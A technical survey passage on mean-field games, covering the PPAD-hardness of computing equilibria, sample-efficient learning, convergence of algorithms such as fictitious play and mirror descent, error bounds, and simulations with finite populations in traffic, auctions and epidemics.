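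Researchers usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-hard, but such a proof is unlikely for computing a mean-field equilibrium. Fleming, Göös and colleagues (2026), in *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model*, recall that if a problem with guaranteed, checkable solutions were NP-hard, then NP would equal co-NP. Every timetabling problem with no solution would then have a short proof that none exists, which few researchers expect.

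The evidence that PPAD is hard comes from cryptography. A fast algorithm for PPAD would refute all the cryptographic assumptions that Batziou, Hollender and colleagues list in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026). These assumptions include strong forms of program obfuscation (2015), the hardness of versions of the "learning with errors" and Diffie–Hellman problems, and, since 2026, the hardness of the "short integer solution" problem on lattices.

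In November 2026, Fleming and colleagues proved without any such assumption that PPAD is hard on average in an idealised setting. In this setting, everyone can query a shared random function, which stands in for a cryptographic hash function. One can then quickly generate problems that no algorithm making polynomially many queries can solve with more than negligible probability. This does not prove that PPAD differs from P, because a real hash function is a program that an algorithm can inspect. Whether standard cryptographic assumptions can replace the random function remains open.

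### A population that encodes a circuit

The first result of Yardim and colleagues concerns only part of the equilibrium problem: finding a distribution μ that satisfies μ = Γ(μ, π) for a fixed policy π in a stationary game. This is a system of linear equations if the transition probabilities don't depend on the population, but if they do, finding even an approximate solution is PPAD-complete. The result holds for "simple" transition probabilities, meaning those that can be written with the four arithmetic operations, maxima and minima.

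The proof starts from generalised circuits, in which every node has a value between 0 and 1. A gate sets a node to 0 or 1, to a weighted sum of two nodes (cut off at 0 and 1), or to the result of comparing two nodes. The wires can form loops, so one can't compute the values in order. Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2015 that, for some fixed accuracy, finding values that approximately satisfy every gate is PPAD-complete.

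Take a circuit with two nodes, u and v. One gate sets u = 1, and the other sets v = u − v, so the solution is v = 1/2. The population has one state for each node and a base state. Let θ be 1/8 divided by the number of nodes, here 1/16. Agents in states u and v always return to the base. Agents in the base move with probabilities

P(u | base, μ) = θ / μ(base),

P(v | base, μ) = (μ(u) − μ(v)) / μ(base),

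and otherwise stay. The construction keeps the second numerator between 0 and θ, and replaces μ(base) by 1/4 if it is smaller than that.

Dividing by μ(base) cancels the size of the group that moves. The share in state u at the next step is therefore θ, and the share in state v is μ(u) − μ(v). In a stable distribution, μ(u) = 1/16 and μ(v) = 1/32, with the remaining 29/32 in the base. Dividing μ(u) and μ(v) by θ gives the circuit's solution, u = 1 and v = 1/2.

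Simulating the population does not find this distribution. If everybody starts in the base, the share in state v is 0 for two steps and then alternates between 1/16 and 0 forever. Averaging over time would solve this small example, but a large circuit can link thousands of loops, and a method that was fast on every such circuit would solve every problem in PPAD quickly. Algorithms for stationary games that compute stable distributions as a subroutine therefore need an assumption that makes this step easy, such as that Γ is contractive. With L = 0.9, 131 steps shrink any initial error by a factor of about a million.

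### Hard games with simple dynamics

In the second result, transitions do not depend on the population distribution and the game lasts only two steps. Computing the population's path under a given policy then requires only matrix multiplication. Finding an equilibrium policy is still PPAD-complete if the rewards are simple functions of the population distribution.

The proof again encodes a circuit, this time in the agents' choices. An equal share of the population starts at each node, and every agent chooses 0 or 1. A node's value is the fraction of its agents who choose 1. At the second step, agents who chose 1 earn the amount by which the node's value falls short of the value the gate requires, and agents who chose 0 earn any excess. For example, suppose the gate is v = u − v with u = 1. If 30% of the agents at v choose 1, the gate requires 70%, so choosing 1 earns 0.4 and choosing 0 earns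 nothing. The only equilibrium is at 50%, where neither choice earns anything.

The mean field can describe a finite group well in such a game, even though its equilibrium is hard to compute. With 1,000 nodes and ten million players, each node has 10,000 players, and the fraction of them choosing 1 has a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point. In the six-state game of the section on growing fluctuations, by contrast, the equilibrium is easy to find but misleading for a finite group.

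The third result covers rewards that are linear in the distribution, again with two steps and transitions that do not depend on the population. Yardim and colleagues show that such a mean-field game can encode any two-player game. Half of the agents start as player 1 and half as player 2. Each agent chooses a strategy and then receives a reward that rises linearly with that strategy's average payoff against the other half. In equilibrium, the proportions of each half choosing each strategy form a Nash equilibrium of the two-player game. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete.

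This construction also shows where monotonicity matters. Let A and B be the payoff tables of the two players. For two distributions that can occur at the second step, the sum in the monotonicity condition is

½ d₁ᵀ (A + B) d₂,

where d₁ and d₂ list the differences in the shares of the two halves. In a zero-sum game A + B = 0, so the condition holds, and linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. Reversing the sign of d₁ reverses the sign of the sum, so the condition fails unless the sum is always zero. It is always zero only if the game is zero-sum apart from payments that do not affect the recipient's own choice. Unless PPAD equals P, the hard games in this construction are therefore all non-monotone.

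### What worst-case hardness leaves open

PPAD-completeness means that no algorithm is fast on every game in the class, unless PPAD equals P. The games in the proofs encode arbitrary circuits, and the theorems do not imply that a typical model of traffic or crowds is hard to solve. They also do not rule out fast algorithms for games with more structure, which the next section covers.

The difficulty grows with the number of states. For a fixed policy on 5 states, a search for an approximately stable distribution can check all 4,598,126 distributions in steps of 1%. With 50 states, there are about 7 × 10^39 distributions. In the original game, the number of joint actions also grows exponentially with N, so the mean-field limit can be a large simplification even though computing an equilibrium is PPAD-complete in both.

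The theorem also concerns only very accurate solutions. In the two-step game with simple rewards, it covers policies with exploitability of at most ε/|S|. The 1,000-node example has 3,000 states, so ε = 0.01 limits exploitability to about 0.000003. An exploitability of 0.01 would allow the agents at ten nodes to choose completely wrongly, because each node has only a thousandth of the population. The theorem does not establish whether this looser target is hard to reach. There is a similar gap for finite games. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* proves hardness when the allowed error shrinks in proportion to 1/|S|, but for a constant error it relies on an unproved conjecture, roughly that satisfying even most of a circuit's gates is hard.

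The rewards in this two-step construction are also unusually sensitive to how the population is distributed. With 1,000 nodes, moving 0.1% of the population can change a reward from 0 to 1. The theorem therefore does not cover large games where this sensitivity has a fixed, moderate limit.

For linear rewards, the allowed error ε is part of the input, so the theorem does not show that any fixed accuracy is hard to achieve. Yardim and colleagues add that it does not rule out an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in 1/ε. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng proved a stronger version of the theorem for two-player games, in which the two-player problem stays PPAD-complete even when ε is an inverse power of the number of strategies. The construction changes ε only by a constant factor, so their result rules out such an algorithm unless PPAD equals P.

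### Learning from little data

The hardness proofs assume the rules of the game are known. A learner that does not know the transition probabilities also needs data, but the amount can be modest even when the computation is hard. Huang, Yardim and He (2023), in *On the Statistical Efficiency of Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, bounded the required data without assuming contraction or monotonicity. Their bound does not depend on the number of agents, but it can grow exponentially with the number of states. Huang, He and Krause (2024), in *Model-Based RL for Mean-Field Games…*, removed this exponential factor from the complexity measure used in the bound.

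In the 2024 paper, the learner knows the rewards and has a list of M candidate models for the transitions, one of which is correct. It can assign one policy to the population and another to a single agent, then observe that agent's path. If rewards depend on the distribution with Lipschitz constant ℓ and add up to at most 1, the number of paths needed for exploitability ε is of order

(H⁷/ε²) × (1 + ℓH)² × |S| |A| × (log M)³,

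apart from further logarithmic factors.

The algorithm works by eliminating candidates that predict the observed agent's behaviour badly. While everybody else follows a fixed reference policy, the population's path is also fixed, so the observed agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. The algorithm chooses reference policies so that each round either removes at least half of the candidates or finds an approximate equilibrium.

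1. If some policy makes the candidates disagree enough, testing it removes at least half of them whichever one is correct.
2. Otherwise, under every policy, more than half of the candidates make similar predictions. The algorithm then constructs a "bridge policy" that is nearly an equilibrium for a model at the centre of this majority. If the real population behaves as this model predicts, the policy is nearly an equilibrium in reality as well. If not, the majority drops out.

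In the epidemic model, the infection factor w and recovery probability p are unknown, and each takes values between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. This gives 10,201 candidates and at most 14 rounds.

A planner for cooperating agents needs information about how the population would behave far from the equilibrium, but a learner seeking the equilibrium does not, because a single deviating agent cannot move the population that far. Suppose a large reward becomes available only when the population occupies a particular 10 of 20 sites. The planner may have to try many of the 184,756 combinations, while competing agents can be in equilibrium without ever finding the right one, since no agent can make the reward available alone. Huang and colleagues proved that learning in mean-field control, the cooperative problem, can require a number of samples exponential in the number of states.

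The comparison with single-agent learning depends on log M being moderate. If nothing is known about how transitions depend on the population, the list must allow for different transitions at every distribution, and log M can grow exponentially with the number of states. This growth is avoided when only a few parameters are unknown, as in the epidemic. The bound is also large in absolute terms, since with H = 10, ε = 0.1, 5 states and 2 actions, it is 10 billion paths before including the factors for ℓ and log M.

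### Why both results hold

The bound on data counts only observed paths, not the computation done between them. When one candidate model remains, the algorithm returns that model's equilibrium. If there is only one candidate from the start, the algorithm needs no data, but it must still compute the equilibrium, which is the problem that Yardim and colleagues proved PPAD-complete.

The earlier rounds also need a lot of computation, because choosing a reference policy requires searching a grid of all policies. With 5 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, a policy consists of 50 probabilities, and a grid in steps of 0.1 has about 10^52 points. Huang and colleagues say that the algorithm needs exponential computation, and they propose a faster heuristic that considers only the equilibria of the candidate models. For the epidemic, this means solving up to 10,201 known games. The heuristic assumes a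 subroutine that solves each game, which they consider realistic when the games are smooth enough or monotone. In their experiments on artificial games, repeatedly mixing the current policy with a best response gave good solutions.

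## When learning algorithms are proved to converge

The faster heuristic of Huang and colleagues solves a sequence of known mean-field games, so it needs a solver that works. Computing an equilibrium is PPAD-complete in general, so unless PPAD equals P, any proof that a solver is fast must rely on an assumption that excludes the hard games. The two most common assumptions are contraction, under which each round of the algorithm brings any two starting points closer together, and monotonicity, under which crowding lowers rewards in aggregate.

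### Repeated best response

The most direct algorithm guesses the population's path and then repeats two steps.

1. Compute a best response to the current path by dynamic programming.
2. Compute the path that the population follows if everybody uses this policy.

If a round leaves the path unchanged, the policy is a mean-field equilibrium. But the path may never stop changing. In the two-road congestion game from the section on competing agents, the reward on road 0 is 1.5 − 2x higher than on road 1 when a share x of the drivers takes road 0, so the equilibrium is x = 0.75. If the algorithm starts from an even split, the reward on road 0 is 0.5 higher, and everybody's best response is to take it. The reward on road 1 is then 0.5 higher, so everybody switches. Once road 0 is empty, its reward is 1.5 higher, so everybody switches back, and the algorithm alternates between x = 0 and x = 1 forever.

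Guo and Laurière prove convergence if the product of two Lipschitz constants is below 1. One measures how strongly the best response reacts to the population's path, and the other how strongly the path reacts to the policy. Their bound on the second constant is

1 + (κ + |S||A|) + … + (κ + |S||A|)^(H−1),

where κ is the Lipschitz constant of the transition probabilities. With 5 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, this is 1.1 billion even if transitions ignore the population. The best response would have to be almost independent of the population for the theorem to apply.

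*Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 result by Kai Cui and Heinz Koeppl for finite-horizon games with finitely many actions. If the algorithm always picks a deterministic best response, the update is either constant or not Lipschitz. This is because there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so as the population changes gradually, the best response either stays the same or jumps.

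Two changes restore continuity. Berkay Anahtarci, Can Deha Karıksız and Naci Saldi use continuous actions and assume that the cost of an action, including its later consequences, is strongly convex. There is then a single best action, which changes gradually with the population. In 2019, Xin Guo and co-authors instead replaced the best response with a softmax policy, the random choice rule from the section on average actions, with probabilities proportional to exp(value/τ) at temperature τ. In a one-step game, this policy is also the exact best response when agents receive an entropy bonus of weight τ.

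### Convergence at the price of bias

In the two-road game, the softmax update is

x′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.5 − 2x)/τ)).

The slope of the softmax response is never steeper than 1/(2τ), so applying it repeatedly converges if τ is above 0.5. But softmax also moves the equilibrium. At τ = 0.5, 62% of drivers take road 0 instead of 75%, and a driver could gain 0.095 in the original game by always taking road 0.

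Damping makes a lower temperature possible. In each round, the algorithm moves only a fraction α of the way towards the new response. Guo and Laurière show that in congestion games of this kind with congestion strength 1, as here, the damped update is a contraction if α is at most 1 and below 2/(1 + 1/(2τ)). The last column below uses α = 1/(1 + 1/(2τ)) and gives the number of rounds that guarantees a hundredfold reduction in the distance to the regularised equilibrium.

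| Temperature τ | Share on road 0 | Exploitability in the original game | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.4% | 0.095 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 70.6% | 0.026 | 26 |
| 0.01 | 74.5% | 0.003 | 233 |

Here damping can replace most of the regularisation, because drivers who avoid crowds push the population back towards the equilibrium and damping only has to prevent overshooting. Damping doesn't help if drivers prefer the more popular road. Suppose the reward for taking a road equals the share of drivers on it. Near an even split, the softmax update then multiplies any imbalance by 1/(2τ). If this factor is above 1, a damped update also enlarges the imbalance, however small α is. A temperature above 0.5 makes the even split stable, but only by removing the two equilibria where everybody takes the same road.

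A short argument limits the bias in any finite-horizon game. The entropy bonus at each step lies between 0 and τ ln k, where k is the number of actions. A policy that is optimal with the bonus can therefore fall short of the best policy without it by at most

Hτ ln k.

With τ = 0.1, two actions, ten steps and rewards between 0 and 1, this is 0.69 out of a maximum total reward of 10. However, the contraction theorems apply only when τ is above a minimum. Akbaş and colleagues note that the available conditions require strong regularisation relative to the model's Lipschitz constants, and that in finite-horizon games the required strength grows with the horizon.

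### Long-run average rewards

Their own theorem, from October 2026, covers stationary games in which agents maximize their long-run average reward. The proof can't rely on discounting, so it needs another way to make the influence of the population's past fade. They assume that, with a fixed probability p, an agent's next state is drawn from a distribution that doesn't depend on its current state, its action or the population. For example, with probability p an agent might move to a random location regardless of what it does.

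Let K₁ bound how strongly the transition probabilities depend on the state, the action and the population, and let ℓ do the same for rewards. Each round of the algorithm solves the regularised single-agent problem at the current distribution and moves the population forward by one step. It multiplies the distance between two populations by at most

K₁ + K₁C/(2τ) + (1 − p), where C = (2ℓ/p)(1 + K₁/p).

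The first term is the direct effect of the population on transitions. The second is its indirect effect through the policy, which a higher temperature weakens. The third is the part of the old difference that survives one step. If K₁ is below p, the sum is below 1 for any temperature above

K₁ℓ(p + K₁) / (p²(p − K₁)).

The regularised equilibrium distribution is then unique, and the algorithm converges to it geometrically.

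The requirement that K₁ be below p is severe because K₁ also covers the effect of an agent's own action. Suppose agents choose their next location freely, except that with probability p they land in a random one. Then K₁ = 1 − p, so more than half of all moves must be random. With p = 0.6 and ℓ = 1, the temperature must exceed 5.6. If there are two locations to choose from, an agent then picks the better one at most 65% of the time. With p = 0.9, the threshold falls to 0.15. Just above it, agents choose an action worth 0.5 more than the alternative about 96% of the time, but nine out of ten moves are random regardless of what they choose.

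When the rules are unknown, Akbaş and colleagues replace the exact solution at each round with Q-learning on a simulator. The simulator takes any state, action and population distribution and returns a reward and a sampled next state. The mean-square error of the learned values falls like 1/n after n updates, with constants that do not depend on the temperature. In the example with p = 0.9 and two locations, their bound guarantees a typical error of 0.1 for a single population distribution after about 57 million updates of four samples each.

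Much less is known about stationary games without regularisation. Akbaş and colleagues cite one algorithm with finite-time guarantees for average rewards. It relies on a different structural condition and allows several equilibria. With finitely many actions, proofs cannot start from contraction of the best response, and it is an open question which natural classes of these games have fast algorithms.

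### Why averaging works in monotone games

Monotonicity allows convergence proofs without regularisation. The basic algorithm is fictitious play, which in each round computes a best response to the average of all past populations and then adds the resulting population to that average.

In the two-road game, the best response still jumps between the roads, but each jump moves the average less than the one before. After 100 rounds, the average is within one percentage point of 75%, but the latest response still sends everybody down one road. Using the last policy instead of the average therefore gives one of the worst possible answers.

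The average must also weight each policy at each state by the share of the population it brings there. If one policy brings 90% of the population to a junction and turns left, while another brings 10% and turns right, the averaged policy should turn left 90% of the time. When transitions do not depend on the population, this policy reproduces the averaged path exactly. Guo and Laurière warn that otherwise it may not.

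A short calculation in continuous training time shows why exploitability falls when transitions ignore the population. Let ν be the averaged occupation measure, which lists the share of the population in each state taking each action at each step, and let b be the occupation measure of a best response to ν. Expected reward is the sum of rewards weighted by these shares, so

E = Σ r(ν) × (b − ν).

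Fictitious play moves ν towards b at velocity (b − ν)/t. This reduces E at the rate E/t, because the population gets closer to its best response. It also changes the rewards, but under monotonicity this second effect can't increase E. The product t × E therefore never rises, which gives the rate 1/t mentioned in the first section. If agents prefer crowds, the second effect has the opposite sign and the proof fails.

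Some games in which agents prefer crowds have a different useful structure called a potential, a single function of the population whose slope in every direction matches the agents' incentives. For example, if the reward for taking a road equals the share of drivers on it, half the sum of the squared shares is a potential. Fictitious play then becomes a standard optimisation method that climbs this function, and Guo and Laurière cite convergence rates for potential games under regularity conditions.

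Online mirror descent avoids computing best responses. Each round has three steps.

1. Evaluate the current policy against the population it produces, which gives a value for every action in every state.
2. Add these values, times a step size, to a running total.
3. Use the softmax of the running total as the next policy.

Starting from an even split with a step size of 1, the share on road 0 is 62% after one round, 68% after two and 74.9% after ten. Using softmax policies introduces no bias here, because the total keeps changing until both roads give the same reward. With a step size of 8, each round near the equilibrium overshoots it by twice the previous error. Guo and Laurière therefore treat two claims separately. Under monotonicity, convergence has been proved for continuous-time versions of the dynamics, but the algorithm a computer runs needs its own analysis, with conditions on the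 step size.

### The last policy when there are several equilibria

The monotonicity condition allows the sum in its definition to be zero, and then the equilibrium need not be unique. In the zero-sum construction from the previous section, where one half of the population plays against the other, the sum is always zero. Simple gradient methods can circle the solution of such games. For example, one side chooses a number x to minimize the product xy, while the other chooses y to maximize it. If both follow their own gradients with a step size of 0.1, their distance from the solution (0, 0) grows by 0.5% per step, or 145-fold in 1,000 steps.

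Aydın, Başar and Saldi (2026), in *Monotone Inclusion Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games*, prevent this by pulling every iterate back towards the starting point. Their August 2026 algorithm works directly with the occupation measure ν. In round k it

- shifts ν towards state-action pairs with high current rewards, by a step of size proportional to 1/√k;
- moves ν towards the initial ν₀ by a fraction proportional to 1/k;
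- replaces the result by the nearest occupation measure that obeys the transition probabilities.

The last step is a quadratic program, solvable in polynomial time. The last iterate converges to an exact equilibrium without any regularisation, and if there are several, to the one closest to ν₀. Earlier work by Noboru Isobe and co-authors proved that the last policy converges in weakly monotone games, but gave no rate without regularisation. Each step of their algorithm also requires solving a regularised game.

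Aydın and colleagues measure the error by a residual that is zero exactly at an equilibrium, and prove that it falls like 1/√K after K rounds. They also give a two-step congestion game in which this algorithm converges no faster. This is because the two forces on ν have to balance near the solution. The push is of order 1/√k times the residual and the pull is of order 1/k, so the residual is of order 1/√k.

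Their bound also limits exploitability, since a deviation gains at most the residual times the largest distance between two occupation measures, √(2H). With the smallest constant their theorem allows, exploitability is at most about

100 H |S| |A| ℓ / √K.

For 10 steps, 5 states, 2 actions and ℓ = 1, the bound is 10,000/√K, which guarantees an exploitability of 0.1 only after 10 billion rounds. The theorem proves that the method works in polynomial time, but its constants are too large for the bound to be useful in planning a computation.

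### Predicting before correcting

*Primal–Dual Kullback–Leibler Mirror-Prox for Dynamic Mean Field Games* (Bayraktar, Ekren and colleagues, 2026) uses another remedy for circling. Each round takes a trial step, computes the incentives there, and then uses them to take the real step from the original position. In the xy example with steps of 0.1, this reduces the distance from the solution to 0.7% of its initial size in 1,000 steps, whereas the simple method multiplied it by 145.

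The November 2026 algorithm is for continuous-time games and updates both the occupation measure and a function u that serves as an agent's value function. It increases the weight of state-action pairs whose cost is low when u is used to account for later consequences. It also adjusts u wherever the occupation measure violates the law of motion. No update requires computing a best response or solving a quadratic program.

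The averaged occupation measure may describe an impossible path, in which agents appear in places they couldn't have reached. Bayraktar and colleagues therefore keep the average's action probabilities and recompute the path from the initial distribution. They prove that this corrected average has an exploitability of order 1/√K, but their theorem doesn't cover the last iterate.

For the same average, they prove the faster rate 1/K for a different measure of error, the Minty gap. Both measures compare a policy with a deviation from it, but the population follows the policy in exploitability and the deviation in the Minty gap. In the two-road game, if 76% of drivers take road 0 instead of 75%, the Minty gap is 0.00005 and the exploitability is 0.015. Close to equilibrium, the Minty gap is proportional to the square of the error in the policy, while exploitability is proportional to the error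 itself. A fast rate for the Minty gap can therefore correspond to a much slower rate for exploitability.

| Method | What converges | Rate for exploitability | Main work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play, continuous training time | Average | 1/t | Best response |
| Online mirror descent, continuous training time | Policy | No general rate | Policy evaluation |
| Isobe and co-authors | Last policy | None without regularisation | Solving a regularised game |
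| Aydın and colleagues | Last iterate | 1/√K | Quadratic program |
| Bayraktar and colleagues | Corrected average | 1/√K | Explicit updates |

The two 2026 theorems assume that transitions do not depend on the population. Without this assumption, a mixture of two possible paths need not be a possible path, and the proofs lose the convexity they rely on. Neither theorem covers the epidemic model or any traffic model in which congestion slows the cars rather than only lowering the drivers' rewards. Aydın and colleagues call this assumption the main limitation of their analysis. They mention one method from 2023 that allows population-dependent transitions, but it requires strict monotonicity and computes a regularised equilibrium.

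### Equilibrium as an optimisation problem

Without contraction, monotonicity or a potential, one can still write the equilibrium conditions as a single function to minimise. This formulation, called MF-OMO (mean-field occupation measure optimisation), has three variables. They are the occupation measure ν, a value y for each state and time, and a number z ≥ 0 for each state, action and time, which represents the loss from taking that action instead of the best one. The objective is

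‖A_ν ν − b‖² + ‖A_νᵀ y + z − c_ν‖² + Σ zν.

The matrix A_ν contains the transition probabilities, b the initial distribution, and c_ν the negated rewards. The first term is zero if the population's path follows the transitions. The second is zero if y and z are consistent with the rewards. The third is the average loss over the population.

Guo and Laurière present the theorem that the objective is zero exactly at a mean-field equilibrium. At the softmax equilibrium of the two-road game with τ = 0.5, the first two terms vanish if y is minus the reward on the better road and z is the loss on each road. The 37.6% of drivers on the other road each lose 0.25, so the third term is 0.095, which equals the exploitability. In general, any policy with exploitability ε gives a point where the objective is at most ε.

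This equivalence needs no structural condition, but it doesn't make the problem easy. Both A_ν and c_ν depend on ν, so the function can have local minima above zero where a descent method can get stuck. The convergence theorem is therefore local. If rewards and transitions are smooth and belong to a broad class of well-behaved functions, projected gradient descent converges to an equilibrium from any start close enough to one. How close the start must be depends on the game, and nobody can check this condition in advance without some idea of where the equilibria are.

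When rewards are linear in the population distribution and transitions don't depend on it, an exhaustive search can in principle find an equilibrium. At an equilibrium, for each state, action and time, either no agent takes the action or taking it causes no loss. Choosing one of these two alternatives for every state, action and time leaves a linear program to solve. A game with 5 states, 2 actions and 10 steps has 2^100 combinations of choices, so the search is practical only for tiny games.

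Experiments on the limit problem are more encouraging than the theorem. Guo and Laurière tested a game with at least three equilibria, in which animals gather at one of five sites for safety. They started an MF-OMO method near each of three of them, 20 times for each starting radius. At most one run in 20 failed to reach low exploitability, even at the largest radius. At the smallest radius, 65% to 75% of runs ended at the nearby equilibrium, compared with 25% to 45% at the largest. So the method usually found an equilibrium, but the starting point gave limited control over which one.

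Of the methods tested on an epidemic model with 50 time steps, including fictitious play and online mirror descent, only an MF-OMO method reduced exploitability below 1% of its initial value within the time budget. This game has population-dependent transitions and is not covered by the monotone theory. Guo and Laurière list the shape of the MF-OMO objective beyond contractive, monotone and potential games as an open problem.

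### Learning without control over the population

Many learning guarantees assume a simulator that accepts any population distribution as input. Data from N real agents cover only the distributions that the agents' own policies produce. For example, a traffic authority can't observe what happens when 80% of drivers are on one bridge unless it can put them there.

*Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games* (Batuhan Yardim, Semih Cayci, Matthieu Geist and Niao He, 2023) proves convergence when all N agents learn during one continuing run of the N-agent game. Each agent keeps its policy fixed for a period, estimates the values of its actions from its own experience, and then shifts probability towards the better ones. Agents don't need to communicate. Up to logarithmic factors, 1/ε² samples suffice to come within ε of the regularised equilibrium, apart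 from an error of order 1/√N. The proof relies on contraction, so the bias from regularisation remains.

Anran Hu and Junzi Zhang's MF-OML (2024) learns from repeated episodes with N agents and relies on monotonicity instead. After M episodes, the average deviation from equilibrium is of order

M^(−1/4) + N^(−1/2)

under a strong form of monotonicity, and M^(−1/12) + N^(−1/6) under the ordinary form, again up to logarithmic factors. With all constants set to 1, a million episodes leave a learning error of 0.03 in the first case and 0.32 in the second. Weakening the assumption makes the guarantee ten times worse for the same data.

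Most of these theorems concern tables with one entry for each state and action. Large problems need neural networks, and the best-understood results there study how fast the different parts of the learner should change. Fouque, Laurière and Zhang (2025), in *Convergence of Actor-Critic Learning for Mean Field Games and Mean Field Control*, use one network for the policy and another for its value, with continuous states and actions. For the game, the learner follows a single agent and estimates the population from the places that the agent visits:

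μ_{n+1} = (1 − ρ_n) μ_n + ρ_n × (the agent's new location).

With ρ_n = 0.01, each new location has a weight of 1%, and the estimate reflects roughly the last 100 steps.

The ratio of this estimate's learning rate to the value network's determines whether the method addresses a mean-field game or mean-field control. If the estimate changes relatively slowly, the agent learns to respond to a nearly fixed crowd, as a competing agent does. If it changes quickly, the crowd always matches the current policy, so the agent takes into account how its policy affects the crowd, as a planner does. For the control version, Fouque and colleagues divide states and actions into bins and keep a separate population estimate for each bin. They prove convergence first for an idealised deterministic version and then for learning from random samples.

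A proof of convergence does not establish how much accuracy is lost by using a network of limited size. According to Guo and Laurière, guarantees for learning from samples typically rely on assumptions such as realisability, which means the chosen class of functions contains the correct one. They list large or continuous state and action spaces, and sample-efficient learning without a model, among the open challenges.

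### Adding up the errors

The inequality from the first section, E_N(π) ≤ E(π) + 2δ_N, turns these results into a bound for the real game. In a finite-horizon game,

E_N(π) ≤ Hτ ln k + approximation error + sampling error + optimisation error + 2δ_N,

where each error is the exploitability that it adds. A theorem about the distance to an equilibrium must first pass through the Lipschitz constants of the reward and transitions, which can enlarge the error considerably.

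Every term can be computed for the two-road game. Suppose the learner knows how congestion affects rewards but has to estimate the basic advantage of road 0, which is 0.5. It makes 10,000 test trips, half on each road, and the reward of a trip has a standard deviation of 1. The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.02 and is off by 0.016 on average. This error can raise exploitability by at most its own size. The learner runs 50 damped softmax rounds from an even split, with τ = 0.1 and α = 1/6. It stores one probability exactly, so there is no approximation error.

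| Source of error | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Regularisation (actual value) | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Sampling, 10,000 trips | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Unfinished optimisation | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Finite population, general bound | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| Total | 0.11 | 0.05 |

With 100 drivers, the finite-population term is the largest. With 10,000, the regularisation term is the largest, and adding more drivers would barely reduce the total. Lowering τ to 0.01 cuts the regularisation bias to 0.003 but requires more rounds. The sampling term is then the largest, and using a hundred times as many test trips would reduce it to 0.0016.

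The ranking depends on using the general bound for δ_N. In this linear game, the finite population adds only about 0.001 to the exploitability with 100 drivers, so regularisation contributes more at both sizes. With L = 1, doubling the horizon multiplies the finite-population bound by eight but only doubles the bound on the bias, so the finite-population bound is relatively larger in longer games.

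For MF-OML, too, which error is larger depends on N. Under strong monotonicity, its rates give a learning error of 0.03 after a million episodes. This is smaller than the finite-population error of 0.1 at N = 100, but larger than the 0.01 at N = 10,000. Reducing the learning error to 0.01 takes 100 million episodes.

MF-OML and independent policy mirror ascent partly solve the problem of bounding all these errors together, each for a restricted class of games. In November 2026, Guo and Laurière still listed as open the problem of turning finite-population guarantees into bounds that also account for finite samples and finitely many iterations. No general theorem bounds every error in the table for a game with population-dependent transitions, a neural network and no contraction.

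## What simulations with finite populations show

Without a general theorem that covers all the errors together, researchers measure them in simulations. The basic experiment has three steps.

1. Solve the limit problem and keep the resulting policy π.
2. Let N simulated agents use π under the rules of the finite game.
3. Record their average reward, or estimate how much one of them could gain by deviating. Then repeat with other values of N.

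The policy should stay the same while N changes, because otherwise a smaller error may reflect better training. The effect of the group's size is then E_N(π) − E(π), the exploitability among N agents minus the exploitability in the limit.

### Average rewards and single runs

The choice of measure affects how fast the error seems to shrink. Suppose N bidders each bid a random amount between 0 and 1, and the highest half win and pay their bids. As N grows, revenue per bidder approaches 0.375.

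| | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the limit for average revenue | 0.0012 | 0.000012 |
| Typical deviation in a single auction | 0.016 | 0.0016 |

When N grows a hundredfold, the gap between the average reward and its limit shrinks by a factor of 100, but the gap for a single run shrinks only by a factor of 10. The first gap shrinks faster because auctions with high and low revenue nearly cancel in the average. At N = 100, the average reward can therefore closely match the limit even when single runs differ from it by 4%.

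### Searching for a profitable deviation

To estimate exploitability, a tester fixes the policies of N − 1 agents and trains the last one to maximize its reward. The gain it finds is only a lower bound on the true exploitability, because the learner can miss better deviations. In the six-state herding game, for example, a deviator that looks only at its next reward is indifferent between A and B, because the reward for choosing either comes one step later. Yet with a million players, always choosing A gains about 3.2 over 20 steps.

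Sampling noise can also push the estimate up. A tester who picks the best of many deviations after a few simulations tends to pick a lucky one, so the chosen deviation needs fresh simulations. Many may be needed, because a small experiment can miss a real gain. In the two-road game with linear rewards, exploitability is 0.00125 with 100 players. Even if the tester compares both policies against the same simulated crowds and averages out the player's own random choice, the measured gain varies by about 0.02 between simulations. Measuring the gain to within 10% takes about 30,000 simulations with 100 players and three million with 10,000.

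### Traffic

Gu and colleagues tested their Q-learning method for cooperating agents on a network traffic problem. It outperformed existing multi-agent algorithms when N was large, for instance above 50, and also did better than an earlier mean-field control algorithm.

Algorithms that treat the N agents individually have no finite-population error, but they must handle exponentially many joint combinations. The mean-field method can outperform them at N = 50 because they fail to learn, even if its own approximation error is still noticeable, so this result doesn't establish 50 as the point at which the mean-field approximation becomes accurate.

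Comparing the limit directly with the N-player game avoids this ambiguity. Théophile Cabannes and co-authors did so in 2022 for dynamic routing, where drivers choose roads as they travel and crowded roads slow them down. On two small textbook networks, the mean-field approximation was generally very accurate with more than a few dozen vehicles. They also used the limit to model more than 14,000 vehicles on a standard test network with 76 road links.

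### Thousands of slightly different agents

Yardim and He tested their method for nearly symmetric games on three problems. They adapted these from benchmarks that Kai Cui and Heinz Koeppl used in 2021 to compare learning algorithms for the mean-field limit.

- In rock-paper-scissors, 2,000 players choose a move in each of 10 rounds. They differ slightly in how much they care about winning, losing and crowding.
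- In the epidemic, 1,000 agents decide at each of 20 steps whether to go out or isolate. They differ in their infection rates, recovery rates and dislike of isolation.
- In the taxi game, 1,000 taxis serve customers on a small grid for 128 steps, and crowded cells can trap them in a jam. An agent has more than a billion possible states, so the policy has to be a neural network.

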